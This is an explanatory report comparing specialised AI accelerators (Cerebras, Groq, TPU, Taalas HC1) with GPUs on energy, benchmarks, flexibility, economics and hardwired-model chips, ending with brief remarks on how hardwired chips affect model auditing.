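A chip that is waiting for work still uses electricity. Golden and colleagues measured idle power at about 20% of rated power for the NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, 30% for Gaudi, 40% for SambaNova and 80% for Cerebras. The tokens that a system does produce have to account for this energy too. If the system is busy for a fraction u of the time, and its idle power is a fraction i of its busy power, then

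energy per token, relative to constant use = 1 + i × (1 − u) ÷ u

The table assumes that each system draws its rated power when busy. The values in each column are relative to that system's own energy per token at constant use.

| Share of time in use | H100 (i = 0.2) | Cerebras (i = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 34% | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 8.2 |

An H100 usually draws less than its rated power during decode. At 55% of rated power, its figure for 10% use would be 4.3 instead of 2.8, still about half the Cerebras figure.

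Golden and colleagues report that Cerebras matches the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s when it is in use 34% of the time. If both are in use equally often, Cerebras would need about 46% less energy per token than the cluster at constant use and 60% more at 10% use. A Cerebras system that is busy for eight hours each working day is in use only 24% of the week, so it would need more energy per token than the cluster unless its owner switched it off at night. A large online service can keep its chips busier by pooling users from many places.

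The 34% figure is probably not very reliable. The paper also calculates from data sheets that Cerebras needs 0.54 times the power of an H100 for the same peak rate of arithmetic. That is the same ratio, which suggests that the 34% is based on rated speeds, which chips fall far short of during decode, rather than on measured energy per token.

The idle measurements are not fully comparable either. For Cerebras, the researchers added up readings from the whole system's power supplies. For NVIDIA, they used a software tool that reports power for the GPU but not the rest of the server. Some of the difference between 80% and 20% may therefore come from the method. Jouppi and colleagues report that the first TPU also drew much of its full power at low load. At 10% load on CNN0, it drew 88%, compared with 66% for the GPU and 56% for the CPU. They attribute this to a short design schedule that left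 no time for many energy-saving features.

One set of energy results from Golden and colleagues should not be relied on. They report that Cerebras uses up to 74,433 times less energy per byte than an H100 to move data, but their printed formula for energy divides power by time instead of multiplying the two. So a transfer that took twice as long at the same power would appear to use half the energy instead of double. The error may be only in the printing, but a reader can't tell which formula produced the ratios.

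The chips in the study are also ageing. NVIDIA has since released two newer generations of data-centre GPU, Blackwell and Rubin, and Google has released newer TPUs than the v5e. The study did not include NVIDIA's new version of the Groq chip.

### Benchmarks of newer chips

The main source of results for newer hardware is MLPerf, a set of standard tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Companies run the same models on their own systems and submit the results. MLCommons (2026) describes its inference tests as "architecture-neutral", but they compare only the chips that companies choose to enter.

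Few makers of specialised chips enter the MLPerf inference tests. *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* (2026), a post in the newsletter Key Context, lists AMD, NVIDIA and Intel as the chipmakers in the April 2026 round. Google had entered a TPU a year earlier but did not enter one in the next two rounds. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, an article on the following round, again discusses hardware from only those three companies. Their results are also hard to compare. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) notes that the companies used different system sizes, models and test conditions. MLPerf results are therefore of little use for testing the claim that specialised chips are much better at inference.

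The training tests are more useful because Google takes part. In the November 2026 round, companies trained DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, until it reached a set quality. The test covers only a small part of a full training run, so it takes minutes. The times below are from the companies' submissions, as reported in Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* and the Chinese technology site IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*. Chip-minutes are the number of chips multiplied by the time in minutes.

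| Chip | Number of chips | Minutes | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood TPU | 2,048 | 5.03 | 10,300 |
| Google Ironwood TPU | 4,096 | 2.62 | 10,700 |
| Google Ironwood TPU | 8,192 | 1.70 | 13,900 |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 8,200 |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 8,192 | 1.53 | 12,500 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 4,200 |

The GB300 system finished in 10% less time than the TPU system when each used 8,192 chips. The clusters must be the same size for a fair comparison because larger clusters lose more time to communication. Google says its TPUs scaled with 96% efficiency up to 4,096 chips, which matches the times in the table. Efficiency fell to 77% for the next doubling, to 8,192 chips.

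The 10% difference between the TPU and the GPU in this test is small enough that a round of software tuning could reverse their order. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0* reports that tuning alone improved NVIDIA's results by 20 to 85%, depending on the test, and AMD's by about 20%. Number formats may matter too, since it also reports that some companies in the previous round already used 4-bit numbers for part of their training.

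That is far from the first TPU's 15-fold lead, although the 2017 test measured inference and this one measures training. The result also doesn't show which chip is more efficient, because it compares only training times. A TPU could still be the better choice if it used less electricity or cost less to make.

### How to read a claimed speed-up

A claimed speed-up can be large because the new chip is fast or because the tester compared it with a slow alternative. Software can make the alternative slow. When Golden and colleagues switched off standard optimisations on the H100, its time per token rose by a factor of up to 2.14. Cerebras's speed-up over the H100 could have risen from 4.4-fold to 9.3-fold if the H100 had run without those optimisations.

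The measured gain also depends on the age of the chips being compared. By the time Jouppi and colleagues published their results, NVIDIA had a GPU, the P40, with a peak of 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half the TPU's 92 trillion. They left it out of their comparison because it was not available in early 2015. That was a fair way to test Google's decision at the time, but somebody buying chips in 2017 needed a comparison with newer GPUs.

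The chips being compared may also use numbers of different lengths. The first TPU used 8-bit integers, while the CPU in the main comparison used floating-point numbers. Jouppi and colleagues converted only one application to 8 bits on the CPU, and it ran about 3.5 times as fast. If the others had gained as much, the TPU's advantage in work per watt, not counting the host server's power, would have fallen from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

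Limits on response time can change a ratio just as much. The developers of MLP0 required 99% of answers to arrive within 7 milliseconds. Larger batches make each request take longer, so the GPU had to use batches of 16.

| Time limit | GPU, requests per second | TPU, requests per second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 ms | 13,461 (batch of 16) | 225,000 (batch of 200) | 16.7 |
| 10 ms | 36,465 (batch of 64) | 280,000 (batch of 250) | 7.7 |

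Raising the response-time limit by three milliseconds would have cut the TPU's lead by more than half. Google's service required the stricter limit, so the higher ratio was the right one for that service, but it would mislead someone who processes documents overnight.

Language model results also depend on the test conditions. MLPerf has an offline test, in which the system can process requests in any order, and a server test, in which it must respond promptly. NVIDIA explains that in the September 2025 round, the server test for the DeepSeek-R1 model required a first token within 2 seconds and then at least 12.5 tokens a second for each user. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* reports that in the April 2026 round, one system of 288 GPUs reached 2.49 million tokens a second offline and 1.56 million in the server test. With a gap of that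 size, a vendor that compared its own offline result with a rival's server result would overstate its chip's relative speed by a factor of 1.6.

Finally, the efficiency gain for the same chip on the same applications depends on whether the host server's power is counted. Jouppi and colleagues' figure of 41 to 83 times the CPU's work per watt excludes that power, although the TPU cannot work without the server. Including it gives the 17 to 34 times reported earlier. If the CPU also used 8-bit numbers and gained the same factor of 3.5, the TPU's advantage on these applications would be about 5 to 10 times.

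Vendors' claims about new GPUs also shrink when adjusted for power. NVIDIA says Rubin is 2.5 to 3.7 times as fast as the GB300 at inference, but Hardwareluxx notes that Rubin is rated at 2,300 watts and the GB300 at 1,400. Per rated watt, Rubin is therefore 1.5 to 2.3 times as fast. For training, NVIDIA (2026) claims up to twice the performance of the previous generation, and the DeepSeek-V3 times for 1,024 chips support this. Per rated watt, however, Rubin is only about 1.2 times as fast in that test.

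Comparing chip with chip can be meaningless when one of them is a whole wafer. A Cerebras CS-3 has 63 times the peak arithmetic rate of an H100, but only about 1.9 times the rate per watt, and Golden and colleagues find the two roughly equal per unit of silicon area. Buyers usually want to know speed per dollar, which is harder to find. Jouppi and colleagues could not publish what Google paid for its chips, so they used power as a stand-in for cost.

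## What does specialisation cost in flexibility?

A specialised chip runs fewer programs than a GPU, and its owner may need the maker's engineers to get a new model working on it. It can also lose its value quickly when model designs change, and the designer has to recover tens of millions of dollars in development costs before that happens. Some researchers also worry that specialised hardware may hold back new kinds of model, possibly including some that are easier to inspect.

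### Getting a model to run

When Golden and colleagues compared eight platforms, their biggest difficulty was getting models to run properly. Most researchers write neural networks in PyTorch, a software library with more than 3,000 operators (ready-made calculations such as a matrix multiplication or a sine). Groq's and SambaNova's tools each support only a few hundred. If a model uses an unsupported operator, a programmer has to rebuild it from supported ones. For example, Groq's tools lacked PyTorch's standard attention operator, so attention had to run as a series of separate steps.

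Any one model uses only a small fraction of the 3,000 operators. A company that serves the same model for months may never notice the gap, but a researcher who tries new designs will run into it often.

Build times (how long the compiler takes to prepare a model for the chip) have a similar effect. Groq's compiler has to schedule every operation in advance. Golden and colleagues recorded Groq build times of more than 75 minutes, and found that they grew in proportion to the number of chips. On the slowest platforms, compilation took up to 5,000 times as long as on a GPU. Groq also needed new builds more often than the other platforms. Testing ten small changes to a model could therefore involve more than 12 hours of waiting.

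The worst case in the study was an attempt to run a Llama model on nine Groq racks, which took about 1.5 years of coordination and ran into repeated compiler problems. Only models that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand would run, and variants of them would not. The chips could handle the work, since Groq's own online service offered Llama models with up to 70 billion weights, but outside users lacked the software and expertise to do the same.

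Other specialised platforms did much better. Google's TPU and Habana's Gaudi ran all three Llama models in the study, and Golden and colleagues rate their software as the most advanced after the GPUs'. Much of this loss therefore depends on the maker's investment in software, and it can shrink. Golden and colleagues suggest that language models could soon write the missing low-level code in a fraction of the time engineers need. Their Groq results come from Groq's first chip, and NVIDIA's new version may be easier to use.

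Software can't remove limits built into a chip's circuits. Russell Klein of Siemens, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mass Customization For AI Inference*, gives the example of a model that works best with 11-bit inputs and 7-bit weights. The 16-bit multiplier on a standard accelerator would need about 3.5 times as much area and energy as one built for those sizes. But a later model that needed numbers with more bits would run slowly on the specialised chip, or not at all.

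### Changes in model design

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) reports that a new chip typically takes two to three years to develop. It also cites a rule from Google's Jeff Dean that hardware is worth building only if its use will last more than three years. A designer therefore has to predict what models will need five or six years after the work begins.

Models have changed faster than that:

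| Design | In wide use from about | Main demand on the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 2012 | A lot of arithmetic on few weights |
| Transformers | 2018 | Memory for many weights and for the key-value cache |
| Mixture-of-experts models | 2023 | More memory still, and weights that differ from token to token |
| Long reasoning outputs | 2024 | Fast decode and larger caches |

A mixture-of-experts model has many blocks of weights, and a small network selects a few of them for each token. The chip must store all the blocks, but the ones it will use aren't known in advance. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of working before its answer, so it spends far more of its time in decode.

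Such changes made Groq's first chip, which dates from around 2020, less practical. Its 0.23 GB of memory was plenty for an image network such as Inception V4, whose 41 million weights take up 82 MB at 16 bits each. Llama 3.1 70B takes up 140 GB and needs hundreds of these chips. The chip was still useful, since Groq's service was faster than an H100 when few people were using it, but it became an expensive way to run a large model.

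NVIDIA's A100 GPU is about as old as the Groq chip and adapted far better. Golden and colleagues ran all three Llama models on A100s, including two that Meta released four years after the chip. Two A100s have enough memory for the weights of the 70B model. Programmability is only part of the reason, because the A100 would also have struggled with only 0.23 GB of memory. Its designers had made fewer assumptions about both the size and structure of future models.

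Even a small detail built into a chip can go out of date. Neural networks apply a simple function to the output of most layers, and for years the usual one was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Synopsys, a company that licenses chip designs, used to build ReLU into its circuits. Its product manager Gordon Cooper told Semiconductor Engineering that this now looks "ridiculous", because nobody can guess which function researchers will want next. The company's designs now include a programmable table that can stand in for any such function, but the change took a few generations of chips.

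In the same article, Steve Roddy of Quadric describes a similar problem with phone chips. He says that around 2020 chipmakers often designed their neural network units for a handful of image networks, but a typical request now lists 20 or 30 networks of very different kinds. He expects more flexible designs to replace or supplement many of the older units. Quadric sells flexible designs, so this is partly a sales argument.

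A specialised chip can be a good investment even if its useful life is short. Klein argues in another Semiconductor Engineering article that a company building a chip for one application has much less need to plan for future models. Someone may publish a better algorithm 18 months later, but the company is ahead of its rivals until they have custom chips of their own. Whether 18 months is enough depends on how much each chip saves and how many the company uses.

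### The break-even volume

A specialised chip pays for itself if

N × s > F

where N is the number of chips, s is the saving per chip over its useful life, and F is the cost of designing it. The saving is measured against general-purpose hardware that does the same work. Hooker gives a range of $30 million to $80 million for F. The lower figure is for an older manufacturing process and the higher one for the most advanced process of about 2018.

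Suppose that a specialised chip does the work of a 1,400-watt GPU with half the power. In three years of constant use it saves about 18,400 kilowatt-hours. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is $1,840 per chip. The break-even volume is F ÷ s:

| Saving per chip | Chips needed if F = $30 million | Chips needed if F = $80 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1,840 (electricity for three years) | 16,300 | 43,500 |
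| $613 (electricity for one year) | 48,900 | 130,500 |
| $10,000 (electricity and a lower purchase price) | 3,000 | 8,000 |

The second row shows what happens if a change in model design makes the chip obsolete after one year. The third row is closer to the position of a large cloud company, which also pays the supplier's profit margin when it buys GPUs. Avoiding that margin can save more money than using less electricity. The savings in the table are illustrative, and the design costs are probably too low for a chip begun today. Every volume in the table rises in proportion to the design cost, so a chip that cost $800 million to design would need ten times the volumes in the last column.

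The calculation also assumes that the general-purpose alternative stays the same, although new versions come out all the time. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, argue that this is why specialised chips were rare for so long. Between 2000 and 2004, the performance that buyers of ordinary processors got for a dollar improved by 48% a year. Since 2008, it has improved by less than 10% a year. If a specialised chip starts out k times as fast and the general one improves at a rate r, the general one catches up after

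t = ln k ÷ ln(1 + r)

years. A chip with a twofold lead would keep it for 1.8 years at 48% and for nine years at 8%. Since a chip takes two to three years to develop, the faster rate could wipe out a twofold lead before the first chip was ready.

Thompson and Spanuth built a model that combines this effect with the costs of design and production. It gives the following break-even volumes:

| Speed-up from specialising | General processors improve 48% a year | General processors improve 8% a year |
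|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

At the slower rate, a chip that is only twice as fast needs about as many buyers as a chip 100 times as fast needed before, so specialisation is worthwhile for many more applications.

These figures compare specialised chips with CPUs. For AI, the alternative is usually a GPU, and GPUs are still improving quickly. NVIDIA's Rubin took about half as long as its predecessor in the DeepSeek-V3 training test with 1,024 chips. If performance doubled every two years, it would grow 41% a year, close to the rate at which specialisation rarely paid off in the past. This comparison is loose, because Rubin also draws much more power and Thompson and Spanuth measure performance per dollar. Still, the lower volumes they calculate probably make a new AI chip look like a safer investment than it is.

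Thompson and Spanuth are mainly concerned with the applications that can't specialise. When large users move to their own chips, the market for ordinary processors shrinks, so there is less money to improve them, which gives more users a reason to leave. They expect a "fast lane" of applications with custom chips and a "slow lane" of applications left on processors that hardly improve. There was already some sign of this in supercomputers, where, according to The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* (2019), they found that machines with specialised processors were improving their calculations per watt almost five times as fast as machines without them.

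Scientists with unusual calculations are among those likely to be left with general-purpose processors, which improve more slowly, because few of them need the tens of thousands of chips that would justify designing a specialised one. Cloud companies can help by paying to develop a chip and renting it to many small users, as Google does with the TPU. But this works only if the same chip suits all of those users.

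### The hardware lottery

AI researchers with an unusual idea are in a similar position. Hooker calls it a "hardware lottery" when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the standard training method, backpropagation, in the 1960s and convolutional networks in the 1980s, but the field took about three more decades to accept neural networks as promising. CPUs were badly suited to matrix multiplication, so training a network with many layers was impractical. Most of the specialised AI machines of the 1980s did not help either, because their designers had built them for LISP and Prolog, programming languages suited to logical rules.

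GPUs, which companies had developed for graphics, finally gave researchers suitable hardware for training neural networks. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

This is good evidence that unsuitable hardware can delay an idea for decades. It is harder to show that hardware has caused a worse idea to prevail permanently over a better one. Hooker acknowledges that nobody can easily test whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

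Her best recent example is the capsule network, an image recognition design meant to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together. She cites a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard, who found that its unusual operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. The design therefore faced a real disadvantage, but this does not show that it would have beaten convolutional networks on better hardware.

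*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to language models and suggests that hardware built for transformers may lead researchers to neglect text diffusion models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one. This seems a weak example, because existing matrix hardware should suit text diffusion rather well. A chip gets more use out of each weight it fetches when it processes many tokens together.

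Researchers can also influence what chipmakers build. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before the hardware is widely available, which would help create a market for it. Pruning, which removes unneeded weights from a network, offers some precedent. In 2020, Hooker described it as a successful technique that existing chips could not exploit, but the first chips with some support for it were already on sale. However, pruning made commercial models cheaper to run, and an idea without an obvious commercial use would find it harder to attract investment.

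The same reasoning could apply to models that are easier to inspect, although no one seems to have tested this directly. One candidate is a network in which almost all the weights are zero. Each unit then has only a few inputs, so a person has a better chance of tracing what it does.

Matrix hardware saves very little work when a network's weights are mostly zero. A layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs has nearly 17 million weights. If only 1% of them are nonzero, the layer needs about 168,000 multiplications, but an ordinary matrix unit carries out all 17 million. A sparse network with as many nonzero weights as an ordinary one would therefore take up to 100 times as much arithmetic. Some GPUs can skip zeros, but only for half of the weights and only in a fixed pattern, which would reduce this to about 50 times as much.

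Models that branch, such as decision trees, are another candidate. A decision tree applies a series of tests, and the outcome of each determines the next, so a reader can follow how it reached a result. CPUs handle this branching well, unlike matrix units. However, a small decision tree runs quickly on any CPU, so slow hardware is unlikely to be why people don't use one.

The main counterargument is that matrix multiplication is a very general operation. Google's first TPU ran fully connected networks, LSTMs and convolutional networks. Most of the computation in DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts transformer with a very different architecture, is also matrix multiplication. Hooker herself calls matrix multiplication a "safe target" for chip designers. A more transparent model that consisted mostly of large matrix multiplications would be at no disadvantage on today's chips.

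However, LISP and Prolog machines were built to run programs made of explicit rules, which a person can read, and neural networks still replaced those programs.

The hardware lottery is a plausible obstacle for very sparse models, but not for transparent models in general. Researchers could test for this obstacle by comparing a transparent model with an ordinary one twice, first with the same number of useful operations and then with the same running time on a GPU. If the transparent model did well in the first comparison and badly in the second, the hardware would be limiting it.

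### How chipmakers hedge

The most common way to limit these losses is to add matrix units to a chip that remains programmable, as NVIDIA does with its GPUs and Intel with its Xeon processors. Ian Bratt of Arm, which designs CPUs, told Semiconductor Engineering that such a chip is less efficient than a dedicated one but gets much of the benefit. He expects new kinds of model to run on programmable chips first. Once a design has settled, makers of devices such as surveillance cameras can move it to dedicated hardware. Waiting lowers the risk that the dedicated chip will become obsolete, because its workload is fairly stable by the time they pay for it.

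A data-centre operator can also combine different chips in one system. NVIDIA took this approach with Groq's technology. On 24 December 2025, Groq (2025) announced that it had licensed its inference technology to NVIDIA. The licence is non-exclusive, and Groq continues as an independent company, but its founder Jonathan Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other staff moved to NVIDIA. Groq did not disclose the price, but SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts the Groq 3 language processing unit* (2026) puts it at $20 billion.

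On 16 March, NVIDIA (2026) presented the first product, a rack called Groq 3 LPX with 256 chips and 128 GB of on-chip memory. That is 0.5 GB per chip, about twice as much as in Groq's first design but still very little for a large language model. A model with a trillion weights of 4 bits each takes up 500 GB, so it would need four racks. NVIDIA addresses this by running the LPX alongside a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, which has 20.7 TB of HBM.

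One way to divide the work is by type of layer. Language models alternate between attention, which reads the key-value cache, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The feed-forward weights are the same for every user, so it makes sense to keep them in fast on-chip memory. The caches grow with every user and every token, and they need the larger memory of the GPUs. NVIDIA describes the process for each new token:

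1. The Rubin GPUs carry out the attention step, using the stored cache.
2. The LPX chips calculate the feed-forward layer.
3. The two groups exchange intermediate results, and the process repeats for the next layer.

NVIDIA lists two other arrangements. The GPUs can handle prefill while the LPX handles decode, or a small model can propose several tokens at a time for the main model to check. The operator can therefore change how much of the work depends on the specialised chips.

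According to NVIDIA, the LPX was in full production by August 2026, and the cloud company Nebius was the first to adopt it. Groq began by building chips without external memory, but it now plans to offer customers the LPX together with Rubin GPUs, a system that depends on external memory.

There is little independent evidence so far of how well the combination works. NVIDIA claims up to 35 times as much inference output per megawatt for trillion-parameter models, but doesn't give the baseline in its announcement. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured a median of 3,431 tokens a second with a context of 100,000 tokens. That is very fast, but the model tested, Gemma 4 31B, is about a thirtieth of the size of a trillion-parameter model and small enough for its weights to fit in a single LPX rack. Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* notes that the larger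 test will be the system's cost, utilisation and the range of models it can run.

If a future model doesn't suit the LPX, the operator can run it on the GPUs alone, and only the money spent on the LPX racks is at risk. NVIDIA's NVLink Fusion programme offers a similar hedge to companies that design their own chips. They can connect those chips to NVIDIA's network and install them in the same kind of rack, with the same power supply and cooling. The operator can then change the mix of GPUs and custom chips without redesigning the data centre.

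## What happens when a chip is built for a single model?

A chip built for one model can run that model much faster than a GPU, because it doesn't have to fetch the weights from separate memory. Its owner can't load a different model, and nobody can correct the weights after manufacture. An auditor therefore knows which model the chip contains, but any dangerous flaw in that model stays in every chip sold.

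The main example is the HC1, the Llama 3.1 8B chip that Taalas, which is based in Toronto, announced in February 2026.

### Weights in the circuit

The HC1 stores its weights in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents are fixed when the chip is made. Factories build chips in layers and pattern each layer by projecting light through or off a plate called a photomask. In mask ROM, the pattern of one or two layers determines the stored bits. For example, a bit can be 1 or 0 depending on whether a wire connects to the transistor below it. The contents survive without power, and software cannot change them.

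The weights sit beside the arithmetic circuits that use them. Reading weights from external memory is the bottleneck in single-user decoding on a GPU, so this arrangement removes the main reason for HBM. Bajic says the design stores data as densely as DRAM, the kind of memory inside HBM, and needs no liquid cooling or advanced packaging.

Taalas had the chip made on TSMC's 6-nanometre process. According to heise online, it measures 815 mm² and has about 53 billion transistors, or between six and seven for each of the model's 8 billion weights. An ordinary SRAM cell uses six transistors to store one bit. Even at 3 bits per weight, storing the whole model in SRAM would take 144 billion transistors, too many for a chip of this size.

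### Speed and quality

Taalas reports about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, or one token every 59 microseconds. The comparison figures below come from NVIDIA for the H200 (a GPU with faster memory than the H100) and from Artificial Analysis for the others. Heise online also lists these figures.

| Hardware | Tokens per second, one user | HC1's lead |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 230 | 74 times |
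| Groq | 609 | 28 times |
| SambaNova | 916 | 19 times |
| Cerebras | 1,936 | 9 times |

Two outlets tried Taalas's online chatbot and got speeds close to the company's claim. heise online reached almost 16,000 tokens a second. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* reports 15,000 to 16,000 for typical questions, based on the chatbot's own display. In the CNX Software trial, a request for a 100-page book produced a 14-chapter outline in 0.064 seconds. These trials make the claimed speed believable for short texts, but they used Taalas's own service, and heise online noted at the time that no independent benchmarks existed.

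Some of the HC1's lead over GPUs probably comes from its shorter weights, which are a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit. An H100 running this model has a ceiling of about 209 tokens a second with 16-bit weights, and the same formula gives about 1,100 with 3-bit weights. If NVIDIA's figure is for 16-bit weights, shorter weights could account for up to a factor of five.

The lead is also for a single user. An H100 serving 100 users can produce at most about 4,800 tokens a second in total, even with 16-bit weights. Taalas's announcement doesn't give a total for the HC1, so it doesn't show which chip would do more work in a busy service.

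The power claim is harder to use because Bajic writes that the chip consumes a tenth of the power but doesn't say of what. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) compares it with an H200, while CNX Software compares it with the Cerebras chip. The chip would draw 70 watts if the baseline is the H200's 700 watts, but 1,500 watts if it is the 15 kilowatts that heise online gives for Cerebras.

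Short weights also reduce the quality of the answers. Three bits can represent only eight values, compared with 16 for four bits. If the values are evenly spaced over the same range, the gaps are about twice as wide with three bits, and the rounding errors are about twice as large. Bajic acknowledges "some quality degradations" compared with GPUs but gives no test scores. The loss could be small in casual conversation and larger in long calculations, where one error affects every later step. Taalas plans to use standard 4-bit numbers in its second generation, the HC2.

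### What the owner can still change

The owner of an HC1 can change the context length, add small sets of extra weights, and choose the software around the chip.

The context can't be very long. The key-value cache changes with every token, so it needs rewritable memory, which is probably SRAM on the chip because there is no HBM. Each token takes about 131 kilobytes for this model at 16 bits per number. Even if all 53 billion transistors were SRAM, they would hold only about 8,400 tokens, or 34,000 with the cache at 4 bits. The real limit must be lower because the chip also has to hold the model. Llama 3.1 on a GPU accepts up to 128,000 tokens. Taalas measured its published speed with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

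The extra weights are low-rank adapters, usually called LoRA adapters. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weight table W of a layer. An adapter leaves W as it is and adds a correction from two much smaller tables, A and B:

y = Wx + B(Ax)

If the layer has n inputs and n outputs, A has r rows and n columns, and B has n rows and r columns. A typical value for the rank, r, is 16. With n = 4,096 and r = 16, W contains nearly 17 million weights, while A and B together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many. The HC1 can calculate Wx in its fixed circuits and add the correction using ordinary multipliers and rewritable memory.

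An adapter is good at changing a model's style, its willingness to answer certain questions, or its skill at a narrow task, but it has far less capacity for new knowledge. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter article, says adapters give "endless possibilities", which seems overstated because adapters are small, low-rank corrections. Adapters also take up memory that the chip could use for context.

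An operator can change the software around the model as freely as with a GPU. They can rewrite the standing instructions before each prompt, add documents to the prompt, filter the answers, or connect the model to a search engine.

### A new model in two months

Changing the built-in model requires a new chip. Taalas says this is quick because only two of more than 100 layers differ between models, according to SiliconANGLE. The new weights go into those two layers, and the factory can reuse the photomasks for all the others, including those for the transistors. The designers don't have to lay out or test most of the chip again.

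Bajic says Taalas can turn a previously unseen model into hardware in two months. SiliconANGLE reports that two months is the time to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Making an advanced chip from a blank wafer usually takes months more. Taalas could shorten that by storing wafers with the common layers already complete, if the two layers that change from model to model are added late in the process.

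The common layers also fix how many weights the chip can hold and which arithmetic operations it can perform, so a much larger model, or one with a new kind of neural network layer, would need a different base design or more chips. The two-month figure can therefore apply only to models similar to those that Taalas planned for.

In *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out that the HC1's model dates from July 2024, so it was 19 months old at the announcement. He presumes that new models have a long lead time. The model's age isn't strong evidence of that, because Taalas had to develop the whole platform first. But we also can't tell from one finished model how quickly a second would follow.

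Two months to produce a chip for a new model is much shorter than the two to three years a new chip normally takes, which weakens the usual objection that models will change before a specialised chip is ready. It is still slow compared with loading a new model onto a GPU, which takes minutes, and the owner has to buy new chips for every new model.

### Hardwired designs for larger models

Llama 3.1 8B is a very small model by current standards. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chip design for GPT-oss 120B, an OpenAI model with 15 times as many weights. The paper's performance figures are calculations from a detailed circuit layout, not measurements of a built chip.

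The cost of photomasks is the main obstacle. The simplest approach would give each weight its own small multiplier circuit. Liu and colleagues estimate that this would need 176,000 mm² of silicon, divided among more than 200 chips. Each chip would contain different weights and so need its own set of photomasks, and the masks would cost about $6 billion in total.

Their alternative, Metal-Embedding, stores the weights in the routes of the wires. Each weight has 4 bits and therefore one of 16 values. To calculate one output from 2,880 inputs, the chip works as follows:

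1. Wires carry each input to one of 16 regions, according to the weight that the input has to be multiplied by.
2. Each region adds up its inputs.
3. The region multiplies the sum by its weight value.
4. The chip adds the 16 results.

This gives the right answer because ax₁ + ax₂ + ax₃ equals a(x₁ + x₂ + x₃). It also reduces the number of multiplications from 2,880 to 16. A different model needs different routes, but the transistors can stay the same.

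The whole model then fits on 16 chips with a total area of 13,232 mm², and the chips share 60 of about 70 photomasks. Liu and colleagues estimate a one-off cost of $184 million for the first version and $44.3 million for each later change of weights.

The HC1, which has already been built, gives some support to the estimated area. It holds about 10 million weights per square millimetre. The simulated design holds about 9 million, on a newer process but with slightly more bits per weight.

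The performance claims need more caution. Liu and colleagues calculate that the design would produce 249,960 tokens a second, 5,555 times the figure for an H100. That implies only 45 tokens a second for the H100, which suggests a GPU serving very few users. They also calculate that over three years the design would do 8.57 times as much work per dollar as H100s if the weights were replaced every year, and 12.65 times as much if they never changed. If the cost comparison also uses 45 tokens a second, a GPU that produced 400 at the same cost would cancel the 8.57-fold advantage.

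Taalas also plans to run larger models. Its HC2 is meant for models of about 20 billion weights, according to SiliconANGLE, and in February Bajic planned to put a frontier model on it by winter. The Kaitchup reports a simulated speed of about 12,000 tokens a second per user for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, on several chips. At 20 billion weights per chip, the model would need 34 chips. Each would hold a different part of the model, so changing two layers of each chip would require 68 new photomasks.

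Sohu, a chip from the start-up Etched, is less specialised. Liu and colleagues describe it as building the data flow of a transformer into its circuits. It doesn't have one model's weights built in, so its owner could switch between transformer models.

### AMD's purchase of Taalas

AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it had agreed to buy Taalas, and it completed the purchase on 17 November. The announcement doesn't give a price, but a Korean news report (박, 2026) puts it at about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, citing AMD's quarterly report. According to KOSMO's *Drei Ingenieure aus Ex-Jugoslawien*, up to $1.4 billion of that depends on conditions AMD has not published. AMD may therefore pay as little as about $1.5 billion.

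AMD plans to build systems that combine Taalas's technology with its own Instinct GPUs. By November, it had not said which products would use the technology or when they would go on sale (*AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas*). Asianet Newsable's *AMD Buys Toronto AI Chip Startup Taalas* reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, still expects GPUs to make up most of the AI chip market because they can run newly developed models.

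This is the same kind of hedge as NVIDIA's combination of Groq chips and GPUs. The price shows that AMD takes the approach seriously, but it is little evidence of how well the chips would perform with larger models.

### What becomes easier to oversee

Neither Taalas's announcement nor AMD's discusses oversight. The facts about the chips come from the sources already named, but the good and bad consequences for oversight are inferences from those facts.

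An inspector who finds an HC1 chip knows which base model it runs. The inspector would still need to confirm that the chip is labelled correctly, perhaps by comparing its answers to test prompts with those of a reference copy. On a GPU server, the inspector would have to examine the weights in memory, and the operator could replace them a minute later.

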